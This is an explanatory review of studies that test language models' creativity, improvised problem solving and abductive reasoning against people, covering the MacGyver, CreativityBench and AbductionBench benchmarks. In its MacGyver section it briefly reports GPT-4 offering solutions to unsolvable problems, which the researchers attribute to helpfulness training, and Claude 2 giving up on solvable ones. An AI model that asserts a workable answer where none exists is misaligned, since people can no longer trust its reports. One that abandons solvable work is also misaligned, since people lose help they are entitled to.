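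Their other evidence comes from the Divergent Association Task, in which people or models list ten words that are as unrelated as possible. GPT-4 scored at about the 83rd percentile in 2023, while GPT-4o scored at only about the 43rd in 2025. But this test may not measure creativity in models. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, found that two baselines with no creative ability outscored a range of advanced models, because the score measures how unrelated the words are and not whether they are appropriate to anything.

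One model's scores on the word test can vary a lot between runs. Haase and colleagues gave each model the test 100 times with the same prompt. GPT-4.5 averaged about the 75th percentile, but it scored below the average person in six runs. On the uses task, each model's best result was about 25 percentile points above its worst. A score from a single run may therefore be due to luck.

The study's most quoted figure is that only 3 of 1,061 responses (0.28%) reached the top tenth of human scores. Haase and colleagues take this to mean that models rarely produce outstanding ideas. However, the counts in their results suggest that each "response" was a whole list for one object, which might contain as many as 100 uses, while the people gave about seven uses each. The average over a very long list is seldom extreme because ordinary ideas offset the best ones, so a list could contain several brilliant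 uses for a fork and still miss the top tenth.

*Large Language Models show both individual and collective creativity comparable to humans* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested five models from 2023 and 467 people on 13 new creative tasks written in Chinese. The people took the tasks as part of an admission test for a Master's degree. Two of the tasks, which resemble the fork question, asked how you would keep warm and how you would pick fruit from a tall tree if you were stranded alone on a desert island. Others asked for an advertisement for a companion robot, a story based on emojis, or a way to reuse a bicycle pedal.

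The five models averaged the 46th percentile. GPT-4 and Claude, the best two, reached the 52nd. The models did better at divergent thinking (55th) and problem solving (59th) than at creative writing (25th). Models had clearly outscored paid volunteers, but they only roughly matched applicants who were trying to get onto a degree course.

Sun and colleagues also asked how many people one model could replace. They mixed ten answers from a model with answers from randomly chosen people, picked the ten best, and varied the number of people until the model and the people each supplied half of the ten. This took 8 to 10 people, depending on the model, so one answer from a model was only about as good as one person's. Because the ten best of about twenty answers are just the better half, a model can do well on this test by giving consistently decent answers.

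At least in 2023, models matched people on mid-range answers but fell behind on the best ones. When Sun and colleagues pooled all the answers to each task, people wrote about two thirds of the top ten, although they had supplied only about half of the pool on most tasks. As the number of model answers increased from 10 to 50, one extra person was equivalent to about two extra model answers.

### What is known about models from 2026

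No published study seems to have compared the originality of answers from people and from models released in 2026. Research published this year has mostly used older models. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) reports the familiar order on this task, with ChatGPT-4o between highly creative people, who did best, and less creative people.

*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) reports a result more favourable to the models. Teams of models such as GPT-4.1 and o3 discussed a problem and were asked for ideas that were both new and useful, and they substantially outperformed human teams. One suggested reason is that wide knowledge helps more with applied problems than with odd uses for a household object. But the newer models and the team format may also have helped, so it is hard to say how much the type of problem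 mattered.

Research on how much models' answers resemble one another does include the newest models. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, gave the uses task to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, including Claude Fable 5. They did not test people or score how good the ideas were.

### Many models, few ideas

To measure similarity, researchers join all of one respondent's uses for an object into a single text. An embedding model converts the text into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. Texts with similar meanings give arrows that point in similar directions. The distance between two respondents is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between their arrows. It is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The average distance over all pairs measures how varied the group's answers are.

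Wenger and Kenett compared the unusual uses that 102 people and seven unrelated models gave for a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of trousers. The models' answers were more alike, with an average distance of 0.459 between models and 0.738 between people, although the two groups' originality scores were nearly equal. Using models from different companies made little difference, since five models from Meta's Llama family were about as similar to one another as the unrelated models were.

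Some of this similarity may be in the phrasing. If one model writes "making a wind chime" and another writes "making a bookmark", they will look alike partly because both use "making". Wenger and Kenett checked this by keeping only one-word answers. The distances rose to 0.850 for people and 0.708 for models, which halved the gap but left a clear difference. Telling the models to be bold and original, and offering them $200 for the top score, raised the distance between their full answers to 0.576, still well below the figure for people.

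Newer models appear to be even more alike. Patel and colleagues divided the releases into nine successive periods and compared models from different providers within each one. The average distance on the uses task fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest, and the trend was downward in all 1,000 selections of models they drew. Models could all be converging on better ideas, so the trend does not show that they are becoming less creative, as Patel and colleagues conclude. The comparison also did not control for answer length, and longer answers looked slightly more alike in Wenger and Kenett's tests.

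A group can get high scores with few distinct ideas, because raters judge each answer by itself. Suppose ten people each suggest a different use for a fork and their ratings average 2.5, while ten models all suggest a wind chime and each get a 4. The number of different ideas matters to anyone who needs a solution. If each idea has an independent 20% chance of working, ten different ideas give an 89% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.8^10), compared with 20% for the same idea suggested ten times.

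Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, tested whether people's wider range consists mostly of bad ideas. They grouped answers into clusters by meaning and gave an answer a high score if it lay far from every cluster or fell between several. For a brick, building things and weighing things down are two crowded clusters. Crushing the brick to make dye is far from both, and stacking bricks for a game of "extreme Jenga" falls between clusters.

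One study compared 240 people with 66 models on unusual uses for a brick, and people's answers ranged much further outside the common clusters. People whose answers were least like the models' got slightly higher originality ratings (a standardised slope of 0.17), so people's unusual answers were not just the poor ones. In the same study, participants advised a student whose roommate was stealing food from the pizzeria where they both worked. The advice least like GPT-5-mini's was more original than the rest and about as effective.

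Moon and colleagues also found that people's answers scored higher on originality the farther they were from the common clusters, but the 66 models' answers did not. One explanation is that models can phrase a familiar idea in a new way, and a scorer who sees one answer at a time mistakes the new wording for a new idea. People who used GPT-4 to think of uses for a fork came up with a narrower range of ideas than people who worked alone.

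### Strange ideas and ideas that work

Most versions of the task give higher scores to stranger answers. Koivisto and Grassini told their raters to value novelty above usefulness. Under that rule, using a fork to knight a hamster is a better answer than using it to pry open a stuck drawer. Someone with a stuck drawer would prefer the second answer, as would anyone testing for resourcefulness.

Haase and colleagues found that the wording of the prompt changed both the models' originality scores and their ranking. One wording asked for uses that were "practical and feasible", and the other said that ideas could be silly or strange as long as they were creative. The models averaged the 63rd percentile for originality with the practical wording and the 71st with the creative one. GPT-4o came first of the 14 models with the creative wording but twelfth with the practical one. A small model from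 the French company Mistral came first with the practical wording and eighth with the creative one.

The scorer measured only originality in both cases, so the results don't show that GPT-4o is bad at practical ideas. A model that followed the instruction to be practical, and so left out the hamster, would have lost points. The practical wording also included the instruction to "think outside the box", so its instructions partly conflicted. A tester who wants practical ideas has to score practicality as well as ask for it.

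Sun and colleagues rated each idea in their desert island tasks separately for novelty and usefulness. The more novel ideas were often less useful. For picking fruit, the correlation between the two ratings was −0.81 among the models' ideas and −0.44 among people's. In both groups, ideas that came later in a list tended to be more novel and less useful.

The researchers multiplied the two ratings. An idea rated 5 for novelty and 1 for usefulness scores 5, while one rated 3 for each scores 9. Adding the ratings would have given both ideas a 6. Multiplication penalises ideas that do badly on either rating, so it suits resourcefulness better than a pure originality score. But the usefulness ratings still record only what a judge thinks would work, because nobody tried the ideas.

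Nakajima and colleagues made a similar change to the word test by requiring the words to fit a given context. Smaller model families then often scored as the most creative, while more advanced ones gave more fitting but less novel words. The researchers suspect that training makes models' answers more appropriate but less novel. Someone who needs a tool could benefit from that tradeoff.

### Which people, and which ability

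The "average person" in these studies is the average of the people the researchers recruited. Koivisto and Grassini paid online volunteers £2 for about 13 minutes, which gave them little reason to try hard. Sun and colleagues tested applicants who stood to gain a place on a course. The two studies also used different tasks, so the effect of motivation alone is unknown. Still, the difference in motivation is a reason to distrust any general claim that models have overtaken people. Even with the same answers, the result can depend on who scores them, as it did in a 2026 study of 4,813 answers.

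Comparisons within one study are safer. If the same models answer two versions of a question and the same scorer marks both, a difference probably comes from the wording. The finding that models' answers resemble one another is also fairly well established, because different researchers have found it with different models and measures. Originality scores are harder to interpret. Some models may have seen published answers for bricks and forks during training. Also, when Wenger and Kenett told models to be as "generic and unoriginal as possible", the average originality score fell only from 0.711 to 0.702, still level with people's.

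Even a trustworthy score would measure only what a model can list on request. It wouldn't show whether the model would think of the fork without being prompted, or which of its forty suggestions it would try first.

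## Problem sets that demand an improvised solution

When a question sets a goal and lists the available objects, as the dough question does, an answer can fail because it calls for a tool that isn't there, uses one that would bend, or doesn't reach the goal. The tester can then see whether a system can identify which of its own ideas would work.

### Problems that an agent cannot solve with what it knows

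Researchers call such questions MacGyver problems, after a 1980s television series about a secret agent who gets out of trouble using paper clips and rubber bands. *The MacGyver Test* (Sarathy and Scheutz, 2017) proposed testing machines for this ability to improvise, since search-and-rescue and household robots will need it. *MacGyver Problems* (Sarathy and Scheutz, 2018) made the idea precise.

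The definition of a MacGyver problem comes from classical planning, where a problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of actions that change one state into another. The definition separates everything an agent could do with its sensors and limbs from the smaller set of things it knows it can do. Let R(s) be all the states the agent could reach from a starting state s, and K(s) the states it can reach with the actions it knows. In a MacGyver problem, the goal lies in R(s) but outside K(s), so the agent has to find out something new about the objects or about itself to reach it.

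Sarathy and Scheutz describe a hypothetical robot arm at a table with a block and a cup. The robot knows one action, picking up an object and putting it down elsewhere, so it can easily move the block if it is allowed to touch it. If it isn't, it might break that action into smaller movements and discover that it can push objects without lifting them. It might also put the cup upside down over the block and find that the block has disappeared from view. If it guesses that the cup now encloses the block, it can slide both across the table. That guess is a small abductive inference, so this test of resourcefulness also involves abduction. Sarathy and Scheutz say that nobody had a general method for solving such problems when they wrote.

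The robot must first detect that its usual methods won't work. Sarathy and Scheutz state that a computer can always determine whether a problem is a MacGyver problem, but that the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In practice, an agent needs rules of thumb for when to give up on its usual methods. Written questions mostly skip this step because wording such as "you have no rolling pin" rules out the usual method.

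A task can also be a MacGyver problem for one agent and routine for another. Nair, Gizzi and Sinapov (2024), in *Creative Problem Solving in Large Language and Vision Models*, describe a robot that must move beans from a jar to a cooker and has a glass but no spoon. The task is impossible only while the robot doesn't know that a glass can hold beans. By the same reasoning, a language model that has read thousands of household tips may not be improvising when it suggests rolling dough with a wine bottle. Sarathy and Scheutz therefore want testers to consider what the agent knew beforehand, along with the difficulty of the problem and the elegance of the solution. Testers can easily establish what a robot with one action knew, but hardly anyone can do this for a language model.

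### How the MacGyver dataset came about

GPT-4 wrote most of the 1,683 problems in the MacGyver dataset. Tian and colleagues had it write each one in three rounds, starting with a plain problem, then adding a detail (such as an object's size or material) that ruled out the earlier solution, then adding objects that the solution probably didn't need. The later rounds made the problems harder, at least for GPT-4. In a sample of 200, the share it solved both feasibly and efficiently fell from 39.1% in the first round to 34.7% in the second and 25.4% in the third.

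Three people checked every problem, deciding first whether it was solvable and then whether an efficient solution required using something in an unconventional way. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.67 for the first judgement and 0.77 for the second. Of the 1,306 solvable problems, 1,073 need an unconventional use. Tian and colleagues also kept 377 unsolvable problems to test whether solvers would recognize that they had no solution.

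Some of those verdicts are debatable. One problem asks how to reheat takeaway food with a car engine, thin foil, a rock, a can of soda and a cloth bag. The official answer is that it can't be done, because the engine is the only source of heat and cooking on it is unsafe. Some drivers do warm foil-wrapped food on their engines, so a model that suggested this would lose the mark on safety grounds even though its physics was right.

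Graders also had to separate efficient solutions from merely workable ones, a difference Tian and colleagues explained with Duncker's candle problem. Sticking the candle to the wall with melted wax and standing the box on the table to catch the drips is feasible but inefficient, while pinning the box to the wall is efficient. Graders who hadn't thought of the best solution tended to call a clumsier one efficient, so when graders disagreed about efficiency, the researchers took the lower rating.

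### People and models in 2023

For the main comparison, 252 people in the UK and seven models answered 323 of the problems. For each problem, the table gives one randomly chosen human answer and one answer from each model except the two lower-scoring versions of Llama 2. All percentages are shares of the whole set.

| Who answered | Workable solution | Correctly explained why there was none | Total correct |
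|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 55.2% | 9.9% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4 | 60.3% | 2.1% | 62.4% |
| Claude 2 | 36.2% | 16.5% | 52.7% |
| Llama 2 (13b) | 39.7% | 2.3% | 42.0% |
| PaLM 2 | 40.6% | 0.0% | 40.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.2% | 11.4% | 40.6% |

GPT-4 produced workable solutions more often than a random person did, and people beat it overall only because they were better at recognising unsolvable problems. Assuming that about 22% of these problems were unsolvable, as in the full dataset, GPT-4 recognised roughly one in ten of the unsolvable ones and people recognised more than four in ten. Tian and colleagues suspect that training GPT-4 to be helpful made it reluctant to say a problem was unsolvable. Claude 2 recognised most of the unsolvable problems but also gave up on many that had solutions. A test with only solvable problems would have ranked GPT-4 above people and missed its tendency to propose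 solutions to unsolvable ones.

The human answers tended to be either perfect or useless, while GPT-4's were more often somewhere in between. With only the best of several answers to each problem counted, people scored 98.8% and GPT-4 scored 92.3%. People did better on household problems, and GPT-4 did better on gardening, farming and fishing. Asked to heat leftover pizza in a hotel room without letting the iron touch it, people wrapped the pizza in foil and ironed it, while GPT-4 chose a more laborious method, boiling a kettle for steam. GPT-4 suggested spraying aphids with garlic water, while one participant had no idea what to do. Garlic spray is an old gardeners' recipe, so GPT-4 probably relied more on memory than on improvisation.

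Tian and colleagues also went through 200 of GPT-4's infeasible solutions by hand. An answer could contain more than one mistake:

| Mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool in a way that is physically impossible | 42.4% | Stapling duct tape onto broken glasses |
| Steps that don't serve the goal | 17.7% | Cutting up a comforter so that it packs smaller |
| Using a tool that isn't there | 16.9% | |
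| Misjudging space | 10.8% | Putting a shoe box inside a DVD case |
| Ignoring a stated restriction | 9.5% | |

GPT-4's lack of a body may not fully explain these mistakes. The human participants had no objects in front of them either, though they had handled scissors and shoe boxes before.

### Whether step-by-step prompting helps

Tian and colleagues tested two methods for reducing physically infeasible answers, such as stapling tape to glass, on 180 solvable problems. In the first, the model checked whether each step was physically possible and revised its plan until it found nothing left to change. This lowered GPT-4's share of infeasible answers by 9.7 percentage points. In the second, the model listed what each object could do, discarded the useless objects, and then wrote a plan. This lowered the share by only 4.3 points but produced more of the efficient solutions. Self-checking didn't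 help the weaker models. Llama 2 always called its first answer mistaken and changed it blindly.

A later experiment found even less benefit. Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityBench*, gave GPT-4.1-mini 100 MacGyver problems with two prompts. One asked for a feasible solution. The other told the model to list the tools, break each into parts, infer the parts' physical properties, work out what those properties made possible, and check every step against the restrictions. GPT-5.2 scored the answers from 1 to 5. The detailed prompt raised feasibility only from 3.44 to 3.52 and physical accuracy from 3.44 to 3.54. In head-to-head comparisons, its answers did worse on creativity.

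Qian and colleagues conclude that models lack knowledge of what objects can do, and that a better procedure can't make up for it. The experiment is rather small for that conclusion, since it used one small model, and with 100 problems a difference of 0.08 could easily be chance. Largely the same team repeated it with pictures of the objects in *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026). This time the detailed prompt raised the creativity score. The pictures may explain the change, but a small effect that changes direction could also be noise. In both versions, the detailed prompt turned few bad plans into good ones.

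### Marking one answer

One problem in the text experiment concerns debris at the bottom of a deep swimming pool. You have no long net, only a short pool skimmer, a pool noodle (a floating foam tube) that has broken in half, leaky goggles and some long tongs.

Qian and colleagues wrote scoring instructions for six qualities, of which four matter most here: whether the plan reaches the goal, whether a person could carry it out, whether it respects the restrictions, and how inventive it is. Here is one way to mark four invented answers on their scales:

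| Answer | Goal | Feasibility | Restrictions | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrow a neighbour's long net | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Push the skimmer's handle into half the noodle to make it longer | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Grip the skimmer with the tongs and reach down from the side | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Dive with the tongs, emptying the goggles each time and resting on half the noodle between dives | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

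The borrowed net would fetch the debris, but it isn't on the list. It loses marks twice for this, because a plan that breaks a restriction also gets the lowest mark for feasibility. The lengthened skimmer is the sort of idea that does well on the fork question, but foam bends and floats, so the skimmer would drift near the surface.

Gripping the skimmer with the tongs might work, depending on the depth of the pool and the length of the tongs, which the problem doesn't specify. The instructions suggest a 3 for goals that a plan reaches only with unstated assumptions. The diving plan loses a mark for feasibility because it needs a competent swimmer, but it uses both damaged objects sensibly, since half a noodle still floats and leaking goggles work for a few seconds.

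Setting a pass mark for the goal and feasibility, and counting novelty only for plans that pass, suits a test of resourcefulness better than averaging these marks. The averages for the noodle plan (3.0) and the tongs-and-skimmer plan (3.5) are close, although the first would almost certainly fail and the second might succeed.

Qian and colleagues gave their model judge a sample solution but told it to accept any other plan that reached the goal. The grading therefore depends heavily on the judge, which may not be reliable. They built CreativityBench so that a computer could instead check answers by matching names.

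### From object to part to use

CreativityBench describes each object by its parts, the attributes of each part, and the affordances those attributes give it. When a key is used to open a taped-up box, the useful part is the tip, the relevant attributes are that it is rigid and fairly sharp, and the affordance is cutting. A solver who names only the key has not yet identified the part, attributes or affordance that make it useful.

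Attributes include temporary states as well as lasting properties. An empty vacuum-cleaner bag can store things, while a full one can serve as a cushion. Affordances also have conditions. A lens from reading glasses can cut tape, but it must be broken first, and the material must be softer than glass. In their example, the researchers rate this use 2 on a scale from 1 (a last resort) to 5 (something people would readily do), because broken glass is dangerous and the glasses are permanently ruined.

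GPT-5.2 filled in the chains for objects from eight settings, including a kitchen, a garage and a garden. The resulting knowledge base has 3,816 object entries, 26,238 parts and 157,427 affordances. The researchers sampled only 400 objects, 50 per setting, and the other entries are the same objects in different materials and conditions. They also required six affordances for every part: its normal use and one improvised use at each of the five levels. Some parts surely have no second use that people would readily choose, but GPT-5.2 had to supply one anyway.

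The tasks start from the answer:

1. Software groups similar affordances together and picks one. An affordance from a small group is a rare use, and one from a large group is a common use.
2. GPT-5.2 invents a situation in which that use would solve somebody's problem, without hinting at the object. For a part that can dampen a surface, it might write about a stained jacket and no wet cloth.
3. A model compares the chosen part with the other parts of the same object. If another part would do the job better, or nearly as well, the software starts again.
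4. The model then compares the chosen part with other objects. It removes any object that would be better or too close to call, and 3, 6, 9 or 12 of the remaining objects become distractors.

This produced 14,280 tasks. The researchers report that 98% of a sample passed human checks, but the sample was 0.1% of the output, which would be about 14 finished tasks.

### Right object, wrong part

Each of the ten models tested read a description of every part of every object, then named one object and one part and explained how to use it. The first two columns of figures show how often the models matched the reference answer. The last two show another model's ratings, from 1 to 5, of whether a person could carry out the proposed action.

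| Model | Right object | Right object and part | Feasibility when both right | Feasibility when both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5% | 25.9% | 3.23 | 2.69 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 24.8% | 3.41 | 2.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 55.3% | 21.5% | 3.48 | 2.16 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 52.6% | 20.9% | 3.18 | 2.33 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% | 18.8% | 2.99 | 1.87 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.1% | 18.2% | 4.39 | 4.30 |
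| GPT-5 Mini | 48.6% | 16.9% | 4.26 | 4.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.5% | 16.7% | 3.67 | 3.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.9% | 15.3% | 3.98 | 3.69 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 57.2% | 11.9% | 3.26 | 3.28 |
| Average | 51.5% | 19.1% | 3.59 | 3.08 |

On average, the models named the right object 51.5% of the time, but the right object and part only 19.1% of the time. When a model had found the right object, it chose the right part 37% of the time. Objects in the knowledge base have about seven parts each, so random guessing would be right about 14% of the time. The models clearly beat chance, but they were much better at linking a whole object to a problem than at working out which part to use. A model can connect keys with opening boxes because the two often appear in the same texts, but that association is less help in choosing between the key's tip and its bow.

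A model can match the part without understanding the mechanism, so Qian and colleagues had the model judge rate the explanations behind the correct answers. The explanations averaged 3.20 out of 5 for physical accuracy and scored lowest, at 2.80, on conditions that the other object must meet, such as being softer than the thing that cuts it.

Larger models did better, but the gains shrank as size increased. Going from 4 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) raised Qwen3's score by about a third, but going to 32 billion added only 4%. GPT-5 Mini scored about 40% above GPT-5 Nano, and GPT-5.2 only 8% above Mini. GPT-5.2, one of the strongest general reasoners tested, also scored below the smallest Qwen model. Qian and colleagues take this to mean that finding unusual uses and reasoning carefully about them are separate abilities. The feasibility ratings also allow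 an interpretation less favorable to the test, discussed in the next part.

Rare uses were harder than common ones, and last resorts were harder than uses that people would readily choose. More distractors also lowered scores, but distractors that could do roughly the same job surprisingly made the tasks easier. Qian and colleagues suggest that this is because several sharp objects in a scene, for example, draw attention to sharpness. The reference answer may also tend to be an obvious choice when it was picked over many similar objects.

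Scores fell much further when the models had to request the object descriptions one at a time. In a test on a tenth of the tasks, Qwen3-32B dropped from 24.9% to 7.0% and GPT-5.2 from 14.2% to 8.3%. Both inspected fewer than three objects on average before answering. GPT-5.2 had inspected the right object in only 8.3% of the cases where it got both the object and the part wrong. It had picked a solution and stopped inspecting objects. This weakness matters more in longer tests such as EscapeBench, which uses simulated escape rooms.

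Detailed step-by-step instructions again made little difference for most models, though on the full set they raised Ministral's score from 20.9% to 24.7% and Llama's from 21.5% to 25.0%. The ordinary prompt already asked for reasoning before the answer, so this comparison measures only the effect of prescribing a particular procedure.

### The trouble with one right answer

CreativityBench gives no credit for a workable answer that differs from the reference, even though a person who needs to open a box would be satisfied with either a key or scissors. Such answers are likely because the tasks include "similar" distractors, chosen because a model judged that they could do the job, only less well. In roughly a third of the tasks, every distractor is of this kind.

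The feasibility ratings suggest that this affects the ranking. When GPT-5.2 chose the wrong object and part, its proposed actions averaged 4.30, almost the same as when it was right and well above the 3.23 for Qwen3-32B's correct answers. GPT-5 Mini's wrong answers scored higher than its right ones. A model judge gave these ratings, and nobody tried the actions. But the ratings are consistent with the GPT models often finding a different solution, and the Qwen models more often matching the expected one without explaining it well.

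Qian and colleagues acknowledge that everyday problems can have more than one valid answer, and say they chose a single reference answer to keep measurement clear. Their filters removed alternatives that were better than the reference or too close to it in quality to rank. They also report that a judge preferred the reference to the models' wrong answers more than 95% of the time, most often because the wrong answer was physically impossible.

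The first part of this defence is reasonable, but the judge's preference is weak support because, before deciding, the judge read a comparison from the task's construction that explained why the reference was better. The analysis of reasons had a similar flaw, since the model that sorted the failures worked from a sentence explaining why each answer had lost. GPT-5.2's own score is also awkward, because it wrote the knowledge base and the tasks but picked the reference object and part less than a fifth of the time when given the finished problems.

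Ten people with backgrounds in science and engineering did no better. On 100 tasks, they chose the right object 45.0% of the time and both the right object and the right part 14.6% of the time. Qian and colleagues attribute this to the effort of comparing long written descriptions, which is plausible, since people normally look at a key instead of reading a list of its attributes. The participants rated the case for the reference answers 3.58 out of 5 for persuasiveness after seeing it. That rating is respectable, but a test on which capable adults score 15% is hard to accept as a measure of everyday resourcefulness. Partial credit would help, and the construction process already records which other parts could work.

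### Pictures, training and newer models

MM-CreativityBench, the picture-based successor, requires less reading. A model sees a scene, requests closer views of objects and their parts, and then gives a final answer. Qian and colleagues found that even the best models scored below 25% on its 333 test tasks, and GPT-5.4 sometimes scored lower than openly available Qwen models. They accept that such problems may have several solutions, but they again built each task around one.

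They also trained Qwen models on examples of careful inspection, and taught them to prefer answers that matched the pictures over answers that relied on invented details. In the best case, this more than doubled the score, so the skill is at least partly trainable. However, the training and test tasks came from the same knowledge base, so some of the improvement may come from learning which answers the knowledge base's makers prefer.

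Both benchmarks date from May 2026. CreativityBench included no Claude models, and neither benchmark could include Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 or Gemini 4, which came out later. The MacGyver problems and their solutions have been public since 2023, so a newer model might score well on them only because its training data included the answers.

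## Tests that ask for the best explanation of the evidence

Anyone can check whether a wine bottle will roll dough by trying it. Explanations of past events are harder to check, since nobody can rerun the morning to see whether a lorry wetted one side of the street. A test of abduction therefore needs a standard for preferring one explanation to another, and the usual standards sometimes conflict.

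### What makes one explanation better than another

A good explanation is plausible in itself and makes the evidence likely. Probability theory combines the two by scoring a hypothesis h, given an observation o, as P(h) × P(o|h). P(h) is how probable h was before the observation, and P(o|h) is how probable the observation would be if h were true.

In the example of the street that is wet on one side and dry on the other, suppose a cleaning lorry comes one morning in twenty and nearly always leaves the street like that. Rain is ten times as common, but it leaves one side dry perhaps one time in fifty.

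| Hypothesis | P(h) | P(o\|h) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lorry cleaned one side | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| It rained | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The lorry is 4.5 times as probable as the rain. Dividing each product by P(o), the overall chance of seeing such a street, would give the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, but P(o) is the same for every hypothesis, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The guesses needn't be exact. With the other figures unchanged, the lorry remains more probable as long as it comes more often than about one morning in ninety.

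The formula also gives a low score to the explanation involving the man with the watering can, even though it would account for the wet half of the street perfectly. If such a man turns up on one morning in 100,000, the explanation's score cannot exceed 0.00001.

Everyday explanations seldom come with numbers, so people also judge them by simplicity and coherence. A simple explanation makes few assumptions. The parts of a coherent explanation fit with one another and with the reasoner's other beliefs. The philosopher Gilbert Harman, whose 1965 paper introduced inference to the best explanation, thought the choice of explanation depended on simplicity and plausibility, among other things. According to Salimi and colleagues' survey *Wiring the 'Why'*, he declined to define these criteria exactly.

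Simplicity and coherence can favour different explanations. Suppose it rained and the sun then dried the unshaded side. If rain has a probability of 0.5, a drying spell of the right length follows one time in ten, and the street then looks as described nine times in ten, the score is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045, the same as for the lorry. The lorry is the simpler explanation because it needs one event instead of two. But if it is Sunday, when the lorries don't run, and the parked cars have wet roofs, rain and sun is the more coherent explanation. A reasoner with all this information could use the formula to choose between them, but test questions often leave the information out.

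Coherence can also mislead. Adding a new driver who forgot to do the other side makes the lorry story more satisfying, but a story with an added detail can never be more probable than the same story without it.

### Short stories, causes and a murder

Chandra Bhagavatula and colleagues introduced the best-known test of this kind in *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (2019), a dataset called ART with 20,000 short narratives and more than 200,000 hypotheses. Each item gives two observations, and the solver has to explain what happened in between. In one item, the narrator's wife has a public holiday off work, and the couple later spend a relaxing evening on the couch. In one version of the task, the solver chooses between two hypotheses, that the couple spent the day cycling at a lake or that they had no time to do anything. Cycling is the better hypothesis because it uses the day off and explains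 why they wanted a rest. In the other version, solvers write the hypothesis themselves.

In 2019 the best model chose the correct explanation 68.9% of the time, compared with 91.4% for people and 50% for guessing. When asked to write an explanation, the best model gave a valid one 45% of the time, compared with 96% for people. In the survey by Salimi and colleagues, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 87.2% of the time, and later models have matched people.

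*e-CARE* (Du, Ding and colleagues, 2022) has over 21,000 questions about causes and effects, together with explanations of why the cause leads to the effect. An item in this style might describe a cook who burned his hand on a pan and ask whether the pan more likely had a steel handle or a wooden one. The explanation would be that metal conducts heat well. Explaining the answer is harder than choosing it, because a solver could pick steel just because steel handles and burns tend to appear in the same texts.

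Detective stories scatter the evidence over hundreds of words. One story from a dataset called True Detective, which Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues reproduce in *AbductionBench* (2026), concerns the murder of a gangster named Louis in a department store's fitting room. A salesman sees Louis alive at 10:36 and finds him dead at 11:10. There are four suspects:

- Ed tried on some suits but had left the fitting room by 10:25.
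- Gene browsed the shirts and never tried anything on.
- George was at the till with the salesman from 10:50 until after 11:00.
- Justin took a sweater into the fitting room at 10:45 and left the department at 11:04 without buying it.

The answer is Justin. Each of the other three could be guilty only if they had slipped into the fitting room when the salesman wasn't looking, so those explanations all need an extra event that nobody saw. This case is easier than most. The average person solves only 47% of True Detective stories, although the best people solve more than 80%.

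GPT-5.6 Luna incorrectly answered Ed after naming Justin as a likely suspect in its written reasoning. An accuracy score would not show this inconsistency. The prompt included a warning that the obvious reading is usually wrong in these puzzles, which may have led the model to reject Justin, the obvious and correct answer.

### One procedure for 27 datasets

Researchers built ART, e-CARE and True Detective separately and scored them in different ways, so nobody could easily tell whether a model that did well on one and badly on another was bad at abduction or just bad at the format. AbductionBench, published in November 2026 by a team that shares its lead author with the *Wiring the 'Why'* survey, puts 27 datasets from ten fields through a common procedure. The fields include medicine, cybersecurity, everyday life and formal logic. The team used 50 items from each dataset and sorted the datasets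 by how the evidence arrives:

| Evidence | Datasets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static: everything at the start | 21 | Read a whole detective story, then name the culprit |
| Passive: a few items at a time, in a fixed order | 1 | Name the group behind a cyberattack after each batch of clues |
| Interactive: the model's own questions or tests decide what it learns | 5 | Question a simulated patient, then give a diagnosis |

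Salimi and colleagues tested eight language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. They did not test GPT-6, Gemini 4 or any Claude model. Half of the eight are small enough that the team ran them on its own machines, so the averages across models are weak evidence of how the strongest systems perform.

On the static datasets, each model answered every item three times under each of two prompts. One prompt asked for the answer directly, and the other asked for written reasoning first. The passive and interactive tasks ran only once per item, and the team turned off the models' built-in reasoning for them, or set it to the minimum if it couldn't be turned off. The scores on these multi-turn tasks may therefore understate what the models can do with more reasoning.

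Software marked the multiple-choice answers and some of the logic problems. For free text, a model judge compared each answer with a reference explanation and scored it 1 or 0. The judge was instructed to ignore differences in wording but to give 0 to an answer that named a different cause or hedged without committing to one. If the reference explanation for the street question were the lorry, a careful answer that considered both a leak and a lorry but favoured the leak would probably score 0, while an answer that just said "lorry" would score 1. The researchers reviewed samples of the judge's verdicts but did not systematically measure its accuracy, and model judges have known faults.

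Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest average, 60.0% with direct answers. The average combines very different tasks, and the differences between them are more informative than the ranking.

### Recognising an explanation and producing one

ART and e-CARE each have one version where the model chooses an explanation and another where it writes one. Models did far better at choosing. The averages below cover all models and both prompts. The middle column rescales the scores so that guessing between two options scores 0%.

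| Dataset | Choosing | Choosing, corrected for guessing | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 84.5% | 69.0% | 38.2% |
| e-CARE | 82.8% | 65.6% | 47.5% |

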